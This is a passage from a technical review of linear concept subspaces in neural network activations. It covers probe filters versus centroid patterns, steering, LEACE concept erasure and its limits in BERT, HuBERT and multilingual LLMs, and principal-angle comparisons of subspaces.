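A probe's weights can be used to compute the class from an activation, but they don't show how activations change with the class. Haufe and colleagues pointed this out for brain imaging in 2014. In their terms, a *filter* is a vector that computes a quantity from the data, and a *pattern* is a vector that describes how the data change with that quantity.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is $s+n$ and the second is $n$, where $s$ is the concept and $n$ is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers $s$ exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). But only the first coordinate changes when $s$ changes, so the pattern is (1, 0). The filter gives the second coordinate a weight of −1 even though that coordinate contains only noise, so a nonzero filter weight is not evidence that a coordinate encodes the concept.

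Centroid directions are patterns, because they describe how the average activation moves from class to class. LDA directions and probe weights are filters. As Sadeghi and Becker explain, we can convert a filter into its pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of the activations. For LDA this always leads back to the centroids. From the SVD of $\widetilde M$,

$$S_Ww_i=S_W^{1/2}\tilde u_i=\frac{1}{\tilde\sigma_i}M\tilde v_i ,$$

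which is a combination of the centred centroids. Using the total covariance $S_W+S_B$ instead of $S_W$ only multiplies this vector by a number, because $S_Bw_i$ is proportional to $S_Ww_i$. The patterns of the $C-1$ LDA filters therefore span exactly the centroid subspace. In the two-class example, multiplying the filter (0.33, 4) by the variances 9 and 0.25 returns the mean difference (3, 1).

Filters and patterns also behave differently when the coordinates change. If $h'=Ah$ for an invertible matrix $A$, a pattern $p$ becomes $Ap$, but a filter $w$ must become $(A^{-1})^\top w$ to give every activation the same score as before. For example, multiplying one coordinate by 10 multiplies that entry of a pattern by 10 and divides that entry of a filter by 10. The cosine between a probe's weights and a centroid direction therefore depends on the scale of each coordinate, which makes it hard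 to interpret.

The mathematics supports using filters to read a concept, but it doesn't establish that patterns are better for steering. If a later layer reads the concept with a filter $q$, adding a vector $v$ to the activation changes the reading by $q^\top v$. For a fixed length of $v$, this change is largest when $v$ points along the filter. In the example with noise, a unit step along the filter (1, −1) changes the reading by 1.41, while a unit step along the pattern (1, 0) changes it by only 1. However, steering with the pattern moves activations the way they naturally differ, so it should disturb the model's other computations less. Whether this outweighs the filter's larger effect on the reading depends on the model.

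### Do probing and steering favour the same direction?

Sadeghi and Becker tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. For each model they took 13 directions from the shrinkage family, with $\lambda$ ranging from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$, and added the mean difference as the end point. For the concept of truthfulness they used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and for sentiment they used positive and negative Yelp reviews.

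They scored each direction as a probe by how often it ranked a random held-out example with the concept above a random one without it. They also steered the model by adding each direction to its activations, and measured how far the output moved towards true answers or positive words. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

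Probing worked best at or near $\lambda=\tau$ in all six combinations of model and concept. The best directions ranked 96 to 98 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. Steering with the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ changed truthfulness only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering with the mean difference.

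These directions were 63 to 76 degrees from the mean difference (cosines of 0.25 to 0.46). Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering results by assuming that only the component along the mean difference has an effect. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or more in every case, which supports the idea that steering depends on the pattern. The prediction was too low in Gemma, where the mean difference has a large component that is useful for neither probing nor steering. A centroid direction can evidently contain much that is unrelated to the concept's effect on the output.

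The gap between the two optima appeared at 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the ranges of near-best directions overlapped in four of the 59. It is less certain that an intermediate direction steers better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the intermediate direction had a 27 to 56 per cent larger effect, but the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen.

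In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker carried directions from one model to another through linear maps fitted on neutral text. They moved mean differences with the forward map and probes with the transpose of the reverse map, because patterns and filters transform differently. The probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target model's above-chance performance, while the mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of its steering effect. These percentages measure different things, and the maps fitted the concept texts worse than the neutral text, so this is weaker evidence that directions for reading a concept are more consistent across models than directions for changing it.

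The main comparison shows that a direction that detects a concept almost perfectly may steer it poorly. However, the comparison covers only two concepts and single directions, so the result may not extend to subspaces with several classes. It also tests closed-form methods, and trained probes may behave differently.

### Earlier results on mean differences

Researchers preferred mean differences for steering before this study. Contrastive activation addition, a common steering method from 2024, adds the mean difference. In work from 2023 and 2024 that Sadeghi and Becker cite, the mean difference sometimes steered better than a trained probe, but those comparisons tested only two fixed directions and could not show where between them the best one lies. For concepts with many values, *CLaS-Bench* (2026) also reports better steering with mean differences than with LDA. When steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct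 towards 32 languages, mean differences scored 84.5 out of 100 on average, and LDA scored 23.6.

Class separation still matters for steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared 36 datasets of assistant behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2-7B-Chat, and steering was more reliable when the classes were better separated along the mean difference. This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's result because they compared directions for the same concept. Within one dataset, turning towards the LDA direction improves the separation but does not make the direction better for steering. But if the classes overlap heavily along the mean difference and separate well along the LDA direction, the mean difference will probably be an unreliable steering vector.

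### Contrastive covariance subspaces

LDA does not necessarily remove the effect of a confounding variable such as topic. Xenos and colleagues propose a method that uses the other classes to find such variables. They first compute the scatter of each class around the common mean of all the centroids:

$$S_c=\Sigma_c+\delta_c\delta_c^\top ,$$

where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance within class $c$ and $\delta_c$ is its centred centroid. For a target class $t$, they then subtract the average scatter of the other classes, multiplied by a weight $r$:

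$$A_t=S_t-\frac{r}{C-1}\sum_{c\ne t}S_c .$$

The $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ span a subspace in which the target class has a lot of scatter and the other classes have little. Projecting $\delta_t$ onto this subspace gives the steering vector. LDA finds one subspace for all the classes, whereas this method finds a separate one for each class. It also subtracts scatter instead of dividing by it, so it doesn't require inverting a matrix.

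To see how this removes a topic, suppose the first coordinate encodes the concept and the second is +3 for cooking and −3 for law. Relative to the common mean, the target class has a first coordinate of 1, and 90 per cent of its texts are about cooking. There are many other classes, all with a first coordinate of about 0 and an even mix of topics. The target's centred centroid is (1, 2.4), which has a cosine of 0.92 with the topic axis. Its scatter along that axis is 9, because every text is 3 away from zero whichever topic it has, and the scatter of the other classes is 9 too. The contrastive matrix is therefore

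$$A_t=\begin{pmatrix}1&2.4\\2.4&9-9r\end{pmatrix}.$$

With one eigenvector, the steering vector's cosine with the topic axis falls to 0.63 for $r=1$, 0.22 for $r=2$ and 0.03 for $r=10$. This doesn't require topic labels, but the other classes must vary in topic.

In the earlier experiment with deliberately skewed topics, this method reduced the cosine with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071 and raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.543, nearly as much as removing the known topic direction. The method also beat six other steering methods on four benchmarks in each of three models. These results used values of $k$ and $r$ tuned for each concept, but fixed values of $k=32$ and $r=1$ still gave the best score in 10 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, so tuning does not explain most of the advantage. Prompting the model to express the concept worked better on AxBench. Using 5 to 10 other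 classes gave most of the benefit, and performance peaked at 20 and fell at 50.

One limitation of the method is that, with two classes and $r=1$, the class means have no influence on the choice of subspace. The centred centroids are $\delta/2$ and $-\delta/2$, so they contribute the same matrix $\delta\delta^\top/4$ to both scatters. These contributions cancel, and $A_t$ is the difference between the two covariances. If the covariances are equal, $A_t$ is zero.

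It is also unsuitable for describing a concept as a whole. If all emotions differ in pleasantness, for example, a large $r$ penalises pleasantness along with topic, because the other emotions also vary in pleasantness. The result is specific to one emotion, whereas the centroid subspace contains the directions that distinguish the emotions from one another.

### Choosing a method

| Purpose | Suitable method | Caution |
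|---|---|---|
| Reading the class of new activations | LDA with shrinkage, or a linear probe with a penalty | Choose the shrinkage or penalty on held-out examples |
| Steering towards a class | The class's centred centroid, or the mean difference for two classes | Compare directions at the same side effect; less than complete shrinkage may work better |
| Steering when topic or style may be confounded with the class | Contrastive covariance subspace | Needs several other classes that vary in the same nuisance |
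| Describing how the class means are arranged | Centroid subspace | Large distances do not imply that the classes are easy to tell apart |
| Measuring how easily the classes can be told apart | Distances between centroids after whitening with shrinkage | Estimate the centroids and the scatter on separate examples from those used for testing |
| Working with few examples per class | Centroid subspace, or LDA with strong shrinkage | The centroids themselves are noisy, so keep only directions that pass a permutation test |

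## Removing the subspace: what information goes and what stays

If a centroid subspace contained everything a model encodes about a concept, no probe could recover the concept after the subspace was deleted from the activations. For linear probes, there is an exact condition for when recovery is impossible. Deleting the centroid subspace satisfies this condition on the data used to compute the centroids, but often not on new data.

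### Equal means defeat every linear predictor

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, consider predictors that compute the class scores with a linear formula, $Ah+b$. They judge a predictor by its expected loss, and assume that the loss is *convex*: the loss at the average of two sets of scores never exceeds the average of the two losses. The cross-entropy loss used to train a softmax classifier is convex. Their theorem states that no linear predictor beats the best constant prediction, under any convex loss, exactly when all the class means are equal. (A constant prediction ignores the activation, for example by always returning the class shares.)

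One half of the proof takes a single line. Because the loss $\mathcal L$ is convex, its average over a class is at least its value at the average activation of that class. If every class mean equals $\mu$, then

$$\sum_c\pi_c\,\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(Ah+b,c)\mid c\big]\;\ge\;\sum_c\pi_c\,\mathcal L(A\mu_c+b,c)\;=\;\sum_c\pi_c\,\mathcal L(A\mu+b,c).$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction with scores $A\mu+b$, so the linear predictor does no better.

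For the other half, take a softmax classifier with zero weights and intercepts that reproduce the class shares. This is the best constant prediction under cross-entropy. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weight vector $q_c$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\pi_c-y_c)\,h\big]=\pi_c\mu-\pi_c\mu_c=-\pi_c(\mu_c-\mu),$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for examples of class $c$ and 0 otherwise. Unless this is zero, a small step along $\mu_c-\mu$ lowers the loss. Any difference between the means, however small, therefore gives some linear predictor an advantage.

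### What an edit has to delete

A linear edit $h\mapsto Ph$ moves each centroid $\mu_c$ to $P\mu_c$. The new centroids are equal exactly when $P$ maps the whole span of the centred centroids to zero. Orthogonal projection, $P=I-UU^\top$, does this if $U$ contains all $C-1$ directions. With fewer directions, the centroids usually still differ. In the example with cat, dog, car and bus, removing only the first direction removes the difference between the animal and vehicle means but leaves the cat and dog centroids 2 apart.

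Removing a probe's directions fails for a different reason. Those directions may not span the centroids, so removing them can leave the centroids separated. In the French and German example with correlated coordinates, the LDA direction was 40 degrees from the centroid direction, and projecting it out orthogonally only reduces the distance between the centroids from 4 to 2.56. Iterative nullspace projection, an erasure method from 2020, therefore trains a probe, removes its directions, and repeats the process on what is left.

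### LEACE

Many projections send the centred centroids to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average. To derive it, assume that the classes have equal sizes and that the total covariance $\Sigma$ has an inverse. Write the edit as

$$h'=h-R(h-\mu).$$

The centroids coincide if $RM=M$, and the average squared change is $\operatorname{tr}(R\Sigma R^\top)$. Substituting $B=R\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $A=\Sigma^{-1/2}M$ turns the problem into finding the smallest matrix $B$ for which $BA=M$. The solution is $B=MA^+$, because any other solution adds a part that acts only on vectors perpendicular to the columns of $A$ and so makes $B$ larger. Since $M=\Sigma^{1/2}A$,

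$$R=MA^+\Sigma^{-1/2}=\Sigma^{1/2}\,QQ^\top\,\Sigma^{-1/2},$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of $A$.

LEACE thus whitens the activation, projects it onto the span of the whitened centroids and undoes the whitening. The vector it subtracts always lies in the span of $M$, just as with orthogonal projection. The size of that vector depends on $Q^\top\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$, which measures the activation along directions in $\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{span}(M)$. These are the LDA directions. With $\Sigma=S_W+MM^\top/C$, multiplying out confirms that

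$$\Sigma^{-1}M=S_W^{-1}M\Big(I+\tfrac1C M^\top S_W^{-1}M\Big)^{-1},$$

and the matrix in brackets only recombines the columns of $S_W^{-1}M$. In the terms of the previous section, LEACE reads the class with filters and deletes it along patterns.

In the French and German example, the LDA direction is proportional to (36, −30), so LEACE subtracts $h_1-\tfrac56h_2$ from the first coordinate, while orthogonal projection subtracts $h_1$.

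| | French | German | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (12, 6), (−8, −6) | (−2, 6), (−2, −6) | |
| After orthogonal projection | (0, 6), (0, −6) | (0, 6), (0, −6) | 54 |
| After LEACE | (5, 6), (−5, −6) | (5, 6), (−5, −6) | 29 |

Both edits make the two languages indistinguishable. LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second, because that part has nothing to do with language. The activations end up on a line that is not perpendicular to the direction of the edit, which makes the projection *oblique*.

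Both edits send exactly the centroid span to zero, up to a constant shift, so the activations left by each edit are a linear function of those left by the other. A linear probe can therefore recover the same information from both, apart from small effects of its regularization penalty. LEACE's advantage for erasure is that it changes the activations less.

### Limits of the guarantee

Sampling error is enough to break the guarantee. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that LEACE equalises the means on the data used to fit it. A probe trained on the same data performs at chance by construction, so its failure doesn't show that a probe would fail on new data.

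In the earlier example, two classes are 4 standard deviations apart, with unit noise in each of 4,096 coordinates. If the estimated centroid difference makes an angle $\theta$ with the true one, deleting the estimated direction leaves the true centroids $4\sin\theta$ standard deviations apart.

| Examples per class | Separation left in new data | Accuracy of the best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
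| 30 | 3.9 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 88% |
| 7,500 | 1.0 | 69% |

The best accuracy before the deletion was 98 per cent, so deleting a subspace fitted to 30 examples per class removes almost nothing. The deletion should work better on correlated activations, for the same reason that they produce less false separation.

Information can also survive on the fitted data if the concept is associated with another one. Take the earlier activations with coordinates of ±1 for French and German and ±3 for cooking and law, and suppose that cooking is the topic of 90 per cent of the French texts and 10 per cent of the German ones. The centroids are (1, 2.4) and (−1, −2.4), and deleting the line through them leaves a single coordinate:

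| | Cooking | Law |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.23 | 2.08 |
| German | −2.08 | 0.23 |

Both languages now average zero, so a logistic probe for language learns nothing. But anyone who knows a text's topic can still tell its language from the activation. Even without the topic, a threshold at zero separates 90 per cent of the French texts from 90 per cent of the German ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. The 10 per cent of texts on the wrong side lie nine times as far from the threshold as the rest, which makes the two means equal. The deletion also damages the topic information, reducing the distance between the mean activations for cooking and law from 6.2 to 0.83.

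He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises for any two associated binary concepts. Any edit that equalises the means of one concept, both overall and within each class of the other, must also remove the linear signal for the other concept. They applied LEACE to activations from four vision models for 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four models, the erased attribute remained detectable among images that shared the other attribute. They propose a variant that equalises the means within each class of the other concept. It preserves more of that concept, but the erased concept can be guessed from the association between the two.

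The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. In the earlier subject-verb example, the agreeing and disagreeing sentences had the same mean from the start, but a nonlinear classifier could still tell them apart perfectly.

### Five estimators on BERT

Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways of finding a concept subspace: logistic regression with one weight vector per class, LDA, centroid PCA (CPCA), the covariance estimator COV and LEACE. They scored each subspace on four measures, using linear probes and a second concept for comparison:

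- *Retention* is the accuracy of a probe for the concept inside the subspace.
- *Leakage* is the accuracy of a probe for the concept on what is left after removal.
- *Purity* is the error rate of a probe for the other concept inside the subspace.
- *Interference* is the error rate of a probe for the other concept on what is left.

A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. The design uses three disjoint data sets, one to estimate the subspace, one to train the probes and one to test them. Earlier erasure studies often estimated the subspace and trained the probes on the same data, which guarantees zero leakage for LEACE.

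For text, the activations came from BERT, an early transformer that converts a passage into vectors. The passages were short biographies labelled with 28 professions and two genders. These are the results for the profession subspaces, in per cent:

| Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity (gender error inside) | Interference (gender error outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
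| LDA | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| CPCA | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| COV | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Random directions | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Best possible | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The best retention is the accuracy on the full activations, and the best leakage is the accuracy of always guessing the most common profession. (Some subspaces exceed the best retention because probes with fewer inputs generalise better.)

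Removing the centroid subspace reduced leakage to the level of guessing, even though the probes used different biographies from the ones that determined the subspace. The logistic regression directions had the highest retention, but a new probe still reached 63.8 per cent accuracy after they were deleted. BERT evidently encodes profession redundantly, and a high-retention subspace is only one of several from which a probe can read it. Researchers who interpret the geometry of one such subspace may therefore find a different geometry in another with equal retention.

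However, a serious weakness of the centroid profession subspace is that it also contains gender information. A probe could identify gender from it with 99.2 per cent accuracy, as accurately as from the full activations. Removing the subspace raised the gender error from 0.9 to 14.8 per cent. The confounding described earlier is probably the cause. If the share of women differs between professions, the centroids also differ along the gender direction. A subspace can therefore pass the leakage test and still contain almost all the information about a second concept.

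LEACE had better purity, with a gender error of 26.6 per cent inside its subspace, because it measures activations along LDA directions, as derived above. These directions suppress whatever varies within a profession, including gender. LEACE should therefore match LDA inside the subspace and the centroid methods outside it. As expected, its retention is within 0.1 points of LDA's and its leakage is within 0.1 points of COV's for professions, genders, phones and speakers.

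Removing the gender subspaces worked much better, probably because two classes require only one direction. Retention was 99.1 per cent for COV and 99.3 for LEACE, so the removal barely affected professions. Leakage was 58.6 per cent, compared with 53.5 for guessing. Gender can therefore look disentangled from profession when one tests the gender subspace, even though the profession subspace overlaps heavily with gender.

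Removing CPCA's gender subspace did more damage than removing COV's, leaving a profession error of 30.5 per cent compared with 26.5 per cent. This is probably because CPCA, as Naowarat and colleagues describe it, does not centre the centroids and so gains an extra direction.

The comparison was repeated after *fine-tuning*, which here meant training BERT further to classify professions. Reading gender along the centroid directions now gave an accuracy of only 73.6 per cent for CPCA, compared with 95.9 for LEACE. Leakage rose to between 66.6 and 68.5 per cent for CPCA, COV and LEACE. Removing a concept cleanly from one version of a model therefore does not guarantee a clean removal after further training.

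### Phones and speakers

The speech experiment used activations from layer 11 of HuBERT. Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspaces from five hours of recordings by 40 speakers. They used recordings by 40 other speakers for the probes, training on 70 per cent of each speaker's frames and testing on the other 30 per cent. Both sets of recordings had the same 39 phones.

| Concept and estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
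|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| Phones, CPCA | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.6 | 21.1 |
| Phones, LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| Phones, best possible | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
| Speakers, logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| Speakers, CPCA | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| Speakers, LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| Speakers, best possible | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

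The phone subspaces contained most of the phone information and little about the speaker. Still, after their removal a probe was 29.6 per cent accurate, nearly four times the 7.8 per cent from guessing. Naowarat and colleagues call the containment strong, which seems generous given this much leakage.

The CPCA subspace poorly isolated speaker information. A probe inside it identified the speaker only 18.1 per cent of the time but the phone 61.3 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 57.7 per cent phone accuracy in random directions. This does not contradict the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that speaker and phone directions are nearly perpendicular, because they compared the leading directions of the two sets of averages, whereas a probe can combine small amounts of phone information from 40 directions. LEACE reduced phone accuracy to 11.7 per cent, because phones vary within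 each speaker and its LDA readings suppress that variation.

Removing any of these speaker subspaces left phone recognition almost intact. This is useful for processing speech independently of the speaker, but it doesn't show that the speaker information is gone.

### Unseen classes

Centroids from 40 speakers span at most 39 dimensions after centring. A new speaker's centroid usually has a component outside that span, which remains after the removal and separates the speaker from others. The theorem does not cover new speakers, because it applies only to classes whose means the edit has equalised.

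Naowarat and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting LEACE to the same recordings that trained the probes. Leakage fell to 2.7 per cent, exactly the level of guessing. (The first two rows of their table for this experiment look misaligned. They give the standard fit a leakage of 75.6 per cent, although the main results give 54.4, and they give the refitted subspace a retention of only 54.5 per cent, although the text describes it as near-optimal. The 75.6 is probably the retention of the refitted subspace.)

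They then fitted LEACE to 1,172 speakers and varied the number of dimensions, still testing on speakers outside the fit:

| Dimensions | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Phone error inside | Phone error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

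Using more speakers reduced speaker leakage even with a 40-dimensional subspace, but bringing it close to chance required removing most of HuBERT's 768 dimensions. A subspace that large also contained nearly all the phone information. No setting in the table removes all the speaker information while leaving the phone information intact.

The same problem should arise for any concept with an open-ended list of classes, such as faces or the world's languages. One can estimate how well a subspace covers the concept by fitting it without some of the classes, removing it from the activations, and training probes to distinguish the omitted classes.

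### Removing language

Punglia and colleagues asked how much of the difference between translations lies in their language subspaces, whether removing the subspaces makes the language undetectable, and how removal affects the model's answers. They fitted the subspaces to the translated MATH competition problems and tested them on MGSM, a set of 250 primary-school mathematics problems professionally translated into the same eleven languages.

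The captured share is again the fraction of the squared length of the translation differences that lies inside the subspace. At the layer where this share was lowest, ten directions from the language means captured between 24.0 and 44.8 per cent on MGSM, depending on the model. DIFFPCA, which compares translations within each problem, captured between 29.6 and 46.2 per cent. Ordinary PCA, fitted without language labels, captured more than the language means in two of the four models. A substantial captured share is therefore weak evidence that a subspace is specific to language, because the directions of largest variation also capture much of the difference between translations.

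To test removal, they compared two kinds of probe. A *frozen probe* trains on the original activations and then classifies the edited ones. A *retrained probe* trains and tests on edited activations. Both used logistic regression and five-fold cross-validation, with all translations of a problem in the same fold. These are the accuracies after removing ten directions at one middle layer, with the lowest retrained accuracy from all the settings tested:

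| Model | Frozen, language means | Frozen, ordinary PCA | Frozen, random directions | Lowest retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 36.4 | 100 | 99.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 18.6 | 100 | 99.71 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.85 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 29.1 | 100 | 99.93 |

Removing the subspace erased almost none of the information about the concept. The retrained probe remained above 99.7 per cent accurate at every layer, rank and strength in the experiment, including when 100 DIFFPCA directions were removed. The removal looks effective in three of the four models if it is judged by the frozen probe alone.

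A frozen probe can fail even if no information about the language is lost. Suppose French activations are (11, 1) and German ones are (9, −1), and the probe predicts French if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 10. Projecting out the first axis orthogonally leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the frozen probe classifies both as German. A retrained probe can still separate them using the second coordinate. Much of the frozen probe's failure here comes from deleting the average first coordinate, 10, which did not distinguish the languages. This may help explain why ordinary PCA directions disrupted frozen probes as much as language directions did.

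Partial removal is an even weaker test. If the edit subtracts only half of the component inside the subspace, doubling the remaining half restores the original activation, so a retrained probe can in principle be as accurate as before.

### Reconciling the theorem with 99.7 per cent

The ten directions computed from the eleven language means span all the differences between those means. Removing them makes the means equal on MATH, so a linear probe trained on exactly those activations would learn nothing. A retrained probe is nevertheless almost perfect, which needs explaining.

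Probes can still identify the language after removal, probably because Punglia and colleagues fitted the subspace to MATH but trained and tested the probes on MGSM. The two corpora differ in difficulty, wording and translation quality, so the language means may not differ along the same directions in both. Suppose the means of two languages are 30 standard deviations apart in MGSM, in a direction 10 degrees from the MATH direction. Removing the MATH direction leaves $30\sin10^\circ\approx5.2$ standard deviations, which is enough for a probe to tell the two languages apart with 99.5 per cent accuracy.

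This is an inference, because the study does not isolate the cause. The captured share was lower on MGSM than on held-out MATH problems in all four models (29.7 against 43.1 per cent for the language means in Qwen2.5-7B), which is consistent with such a tilt. But sampling error could also leave differences between the means, and the study did not run probes on MATH. The DIFFPCA results do not conflict with the theorem, which does not cover them because DIFFPCA's directions need not contain the centroid span.

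A direct test would split the MATH problems into three disjoint sets, one to fit the subspace, one to train the probe and one to evaluate it. If accuracy stayed near 100 per cent, the change of corpus could not fully explain the surviving information. If accuracy fell sharply, most of that information would come from differences between the corpora. Fitting the subspace and the probe to the same MGSM problems would not answer the question, because that probe would fail in either case.

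### Effects on the model's answers

*When Less Language is More* (2025) reported that deleting part of the language subspace improves multilingual reasoning. The study weakened the language component in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper ones, where it is needed to produce text in the right language. Average accuracy on MGSM rose in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 69.8 to 70.8 per cent, and *fidelity*, the share of responses in the language of the question, rose from 79.8 to 84.4 per cent. The study concluded that language and reasoning are separable.

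In the paper's own results, stronger deletion also made models answer in English more often. For Thai questions in QwQ-32B, accuracy rose by more than ten points while fidelity fell from 90 per cent to below 40. Another possible explanation for the gain is therefore that the model switched to a language in which it reasons well.

Another concern is that *When Less Language is More* searched a grid of deletion strengths for the best results. According to Punglia and colleagues, the released code chooses the strength separately for each language, using a score that weights accuracy twice as heavily as fidelity, though they do not claim that the published numbers came from this exact code. Each language has only 250 problems, so such a search can find gains by chance. If an edit with no real benefit randomly changes 25 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, accuracy typically moves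 by 2 percentage points. The best of nine independent settings would then show a gain of about 3 points.

Punglia and colleagues instead applied each of 37 fixed configurations to all eleven languages in Qwen2.5-7B. They varied the subspace, its rank, the edit strength and the removal method, including a version of LEACE. Besides accuracy and fidelity, they measured *joint accuracy*, the share of responses that are both correct and in the language of the question.

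| Edit | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, half the reference strength | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction, reference strength | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

With the most accurate configuration, the model answered nearly one question in five in the wrong language, so joint accuracy fell by 8.8 points. The best joint result came from removing a single direction, which cannot equalise eleven means, so more thorough erasure evidently does not make a better intervention. Only three of the 37 configurations improved joint accuracy, and the 1.6-point gain needs confirmation on other problems because the same benchmark was used both to select the configuration and to evaluate it.

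The 512-token limit on responses makes these results harder to interpret. Without any edit, 79 per cent of the Telugu responses and 37 per cent of the Bengali ones reached it. An edit that makes the model respond in English could raise accuracy simply because English usually takes fewer tokens, so more answers finish within the limit.

Punglia and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt's language is enough to produce such gains, without editing the activations. They replaced the worked examples and the answer cue with English versions and kept the question in its original language. Across nine languages, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 1.8 points, while fidelity fell by 65 points and joint accuracy by 40. So changing the prompt's language alone can produce a gain of the size reported for subspace removal.

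However, explicitly asking the model to answer in the original language can prevent language drift. With this request and English examples, GLM-Z1 reached a joint accuracy of about 72 per cent in each of two runs, compared with 70 and 74 per cent for prompts entirely in the original language. Accuracy with English examples was therefore higher in one run and lower in the other, so it is unclear whether they help when the request is included.

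These experiments do not refute the earlier gains in Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy and fidelity both rose. The two studies used different prompts, length limits and ways of detecting the response language, and their fidelity scores for the unedited model differ by 20 points. But *When Less Language is More* reports accuracy and fidelity as separate averages, which can both rise even if the newly correct answers are in the wrong language. Joint accuracy on the same responses would show whether the model got better at answering correctly in the right language.

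## Testing whether the subspace belongs to the concept and whether the model uses it

A probe can read a concept from directions that mainly encode something else. In BERT, for example, the subspace for profession also contained almost all the information about gender. A probe can also read a concept from directions that have no effect on the model's output. So even when a concept is decodable, we still need to compare its subspace with those of other concepts to test whether the subspace belongs to that concept. To test whether the model uses the subspace, we have to change the activations and observe the output.

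### Principal angles

*Principal angles* measure how close two subspaces are. Let the columns of $B_1$ ($d\times r$) be an orthonormal basis for one concept's subspace, and let the columns of $B_2$ ($d\times s$) be an orthonormal basis for another's. Unit vectors in the two subspaces have the form $B_1a$ and $B_2b$, where $a$ and $b$ have length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is $a^\top B_1^\top B_2\,b$, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of $B_1^\top B_2$. This singular value is the cosine of the smallest principal angle, $\theta_1$, and the others are the cosines of the remaining principal angles.

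Suppose one concept has the basis (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and another has (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87, 0). Then

$$B_1^\top B_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The smallest angle is zero because the subspaces share one direction, even though they differ in the other. It therefore detects any sharing but does not show how much there is. For that we can use the average squared cosine, which is 0.625 here and is the same overlap measure we used to compare refits.

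An observed angle needs a baseline, since two unrelated subspaces are rarely exactly perpendicular. A random unit vector has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed direction, so the squared cosines between two random subspaces add up to $rs/d$ on average. The closest pair of directions is much closer than a typical pair. For large ranks with $r+s<d$, random matrix theory gives

$$\cos\theta_1\approx\sqrt{\tfrac rd\left(1-\tfrac sd\right)}+\sqrt{\tfrac sd\left(1-\tfrac rd\right)} .$$

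The smallest angle between two random subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space is about 85 degrees when both have rank nine, but about 65 degrees when both have rank 199. Random subspaces used for comparison must therefore have the same ranks as the real ones.

### Phones and speakers

Liu and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.13 between the leading speaker directions and their nearest phone directions in a speech model with 512-dimensional activations. This is close to chance, since a random direction in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.11 with the nearest of 39 perpendicular directions. The largest cosine was 0.26, compared with the 0.15 or so we would expect as the largest from twenty random directions, which suggests that the speaker and phone directions overlap slightly.

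This result is informative even though any two unrelated subspaces would look perpendicular, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the averages of both phones and speakers could easily spread out along those same directions. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* provides a better baseline, the same network before training. In the untrained network, the first two speaker directions and the first two phone directions were strongly aligned, so training evidently reduced that alignment.

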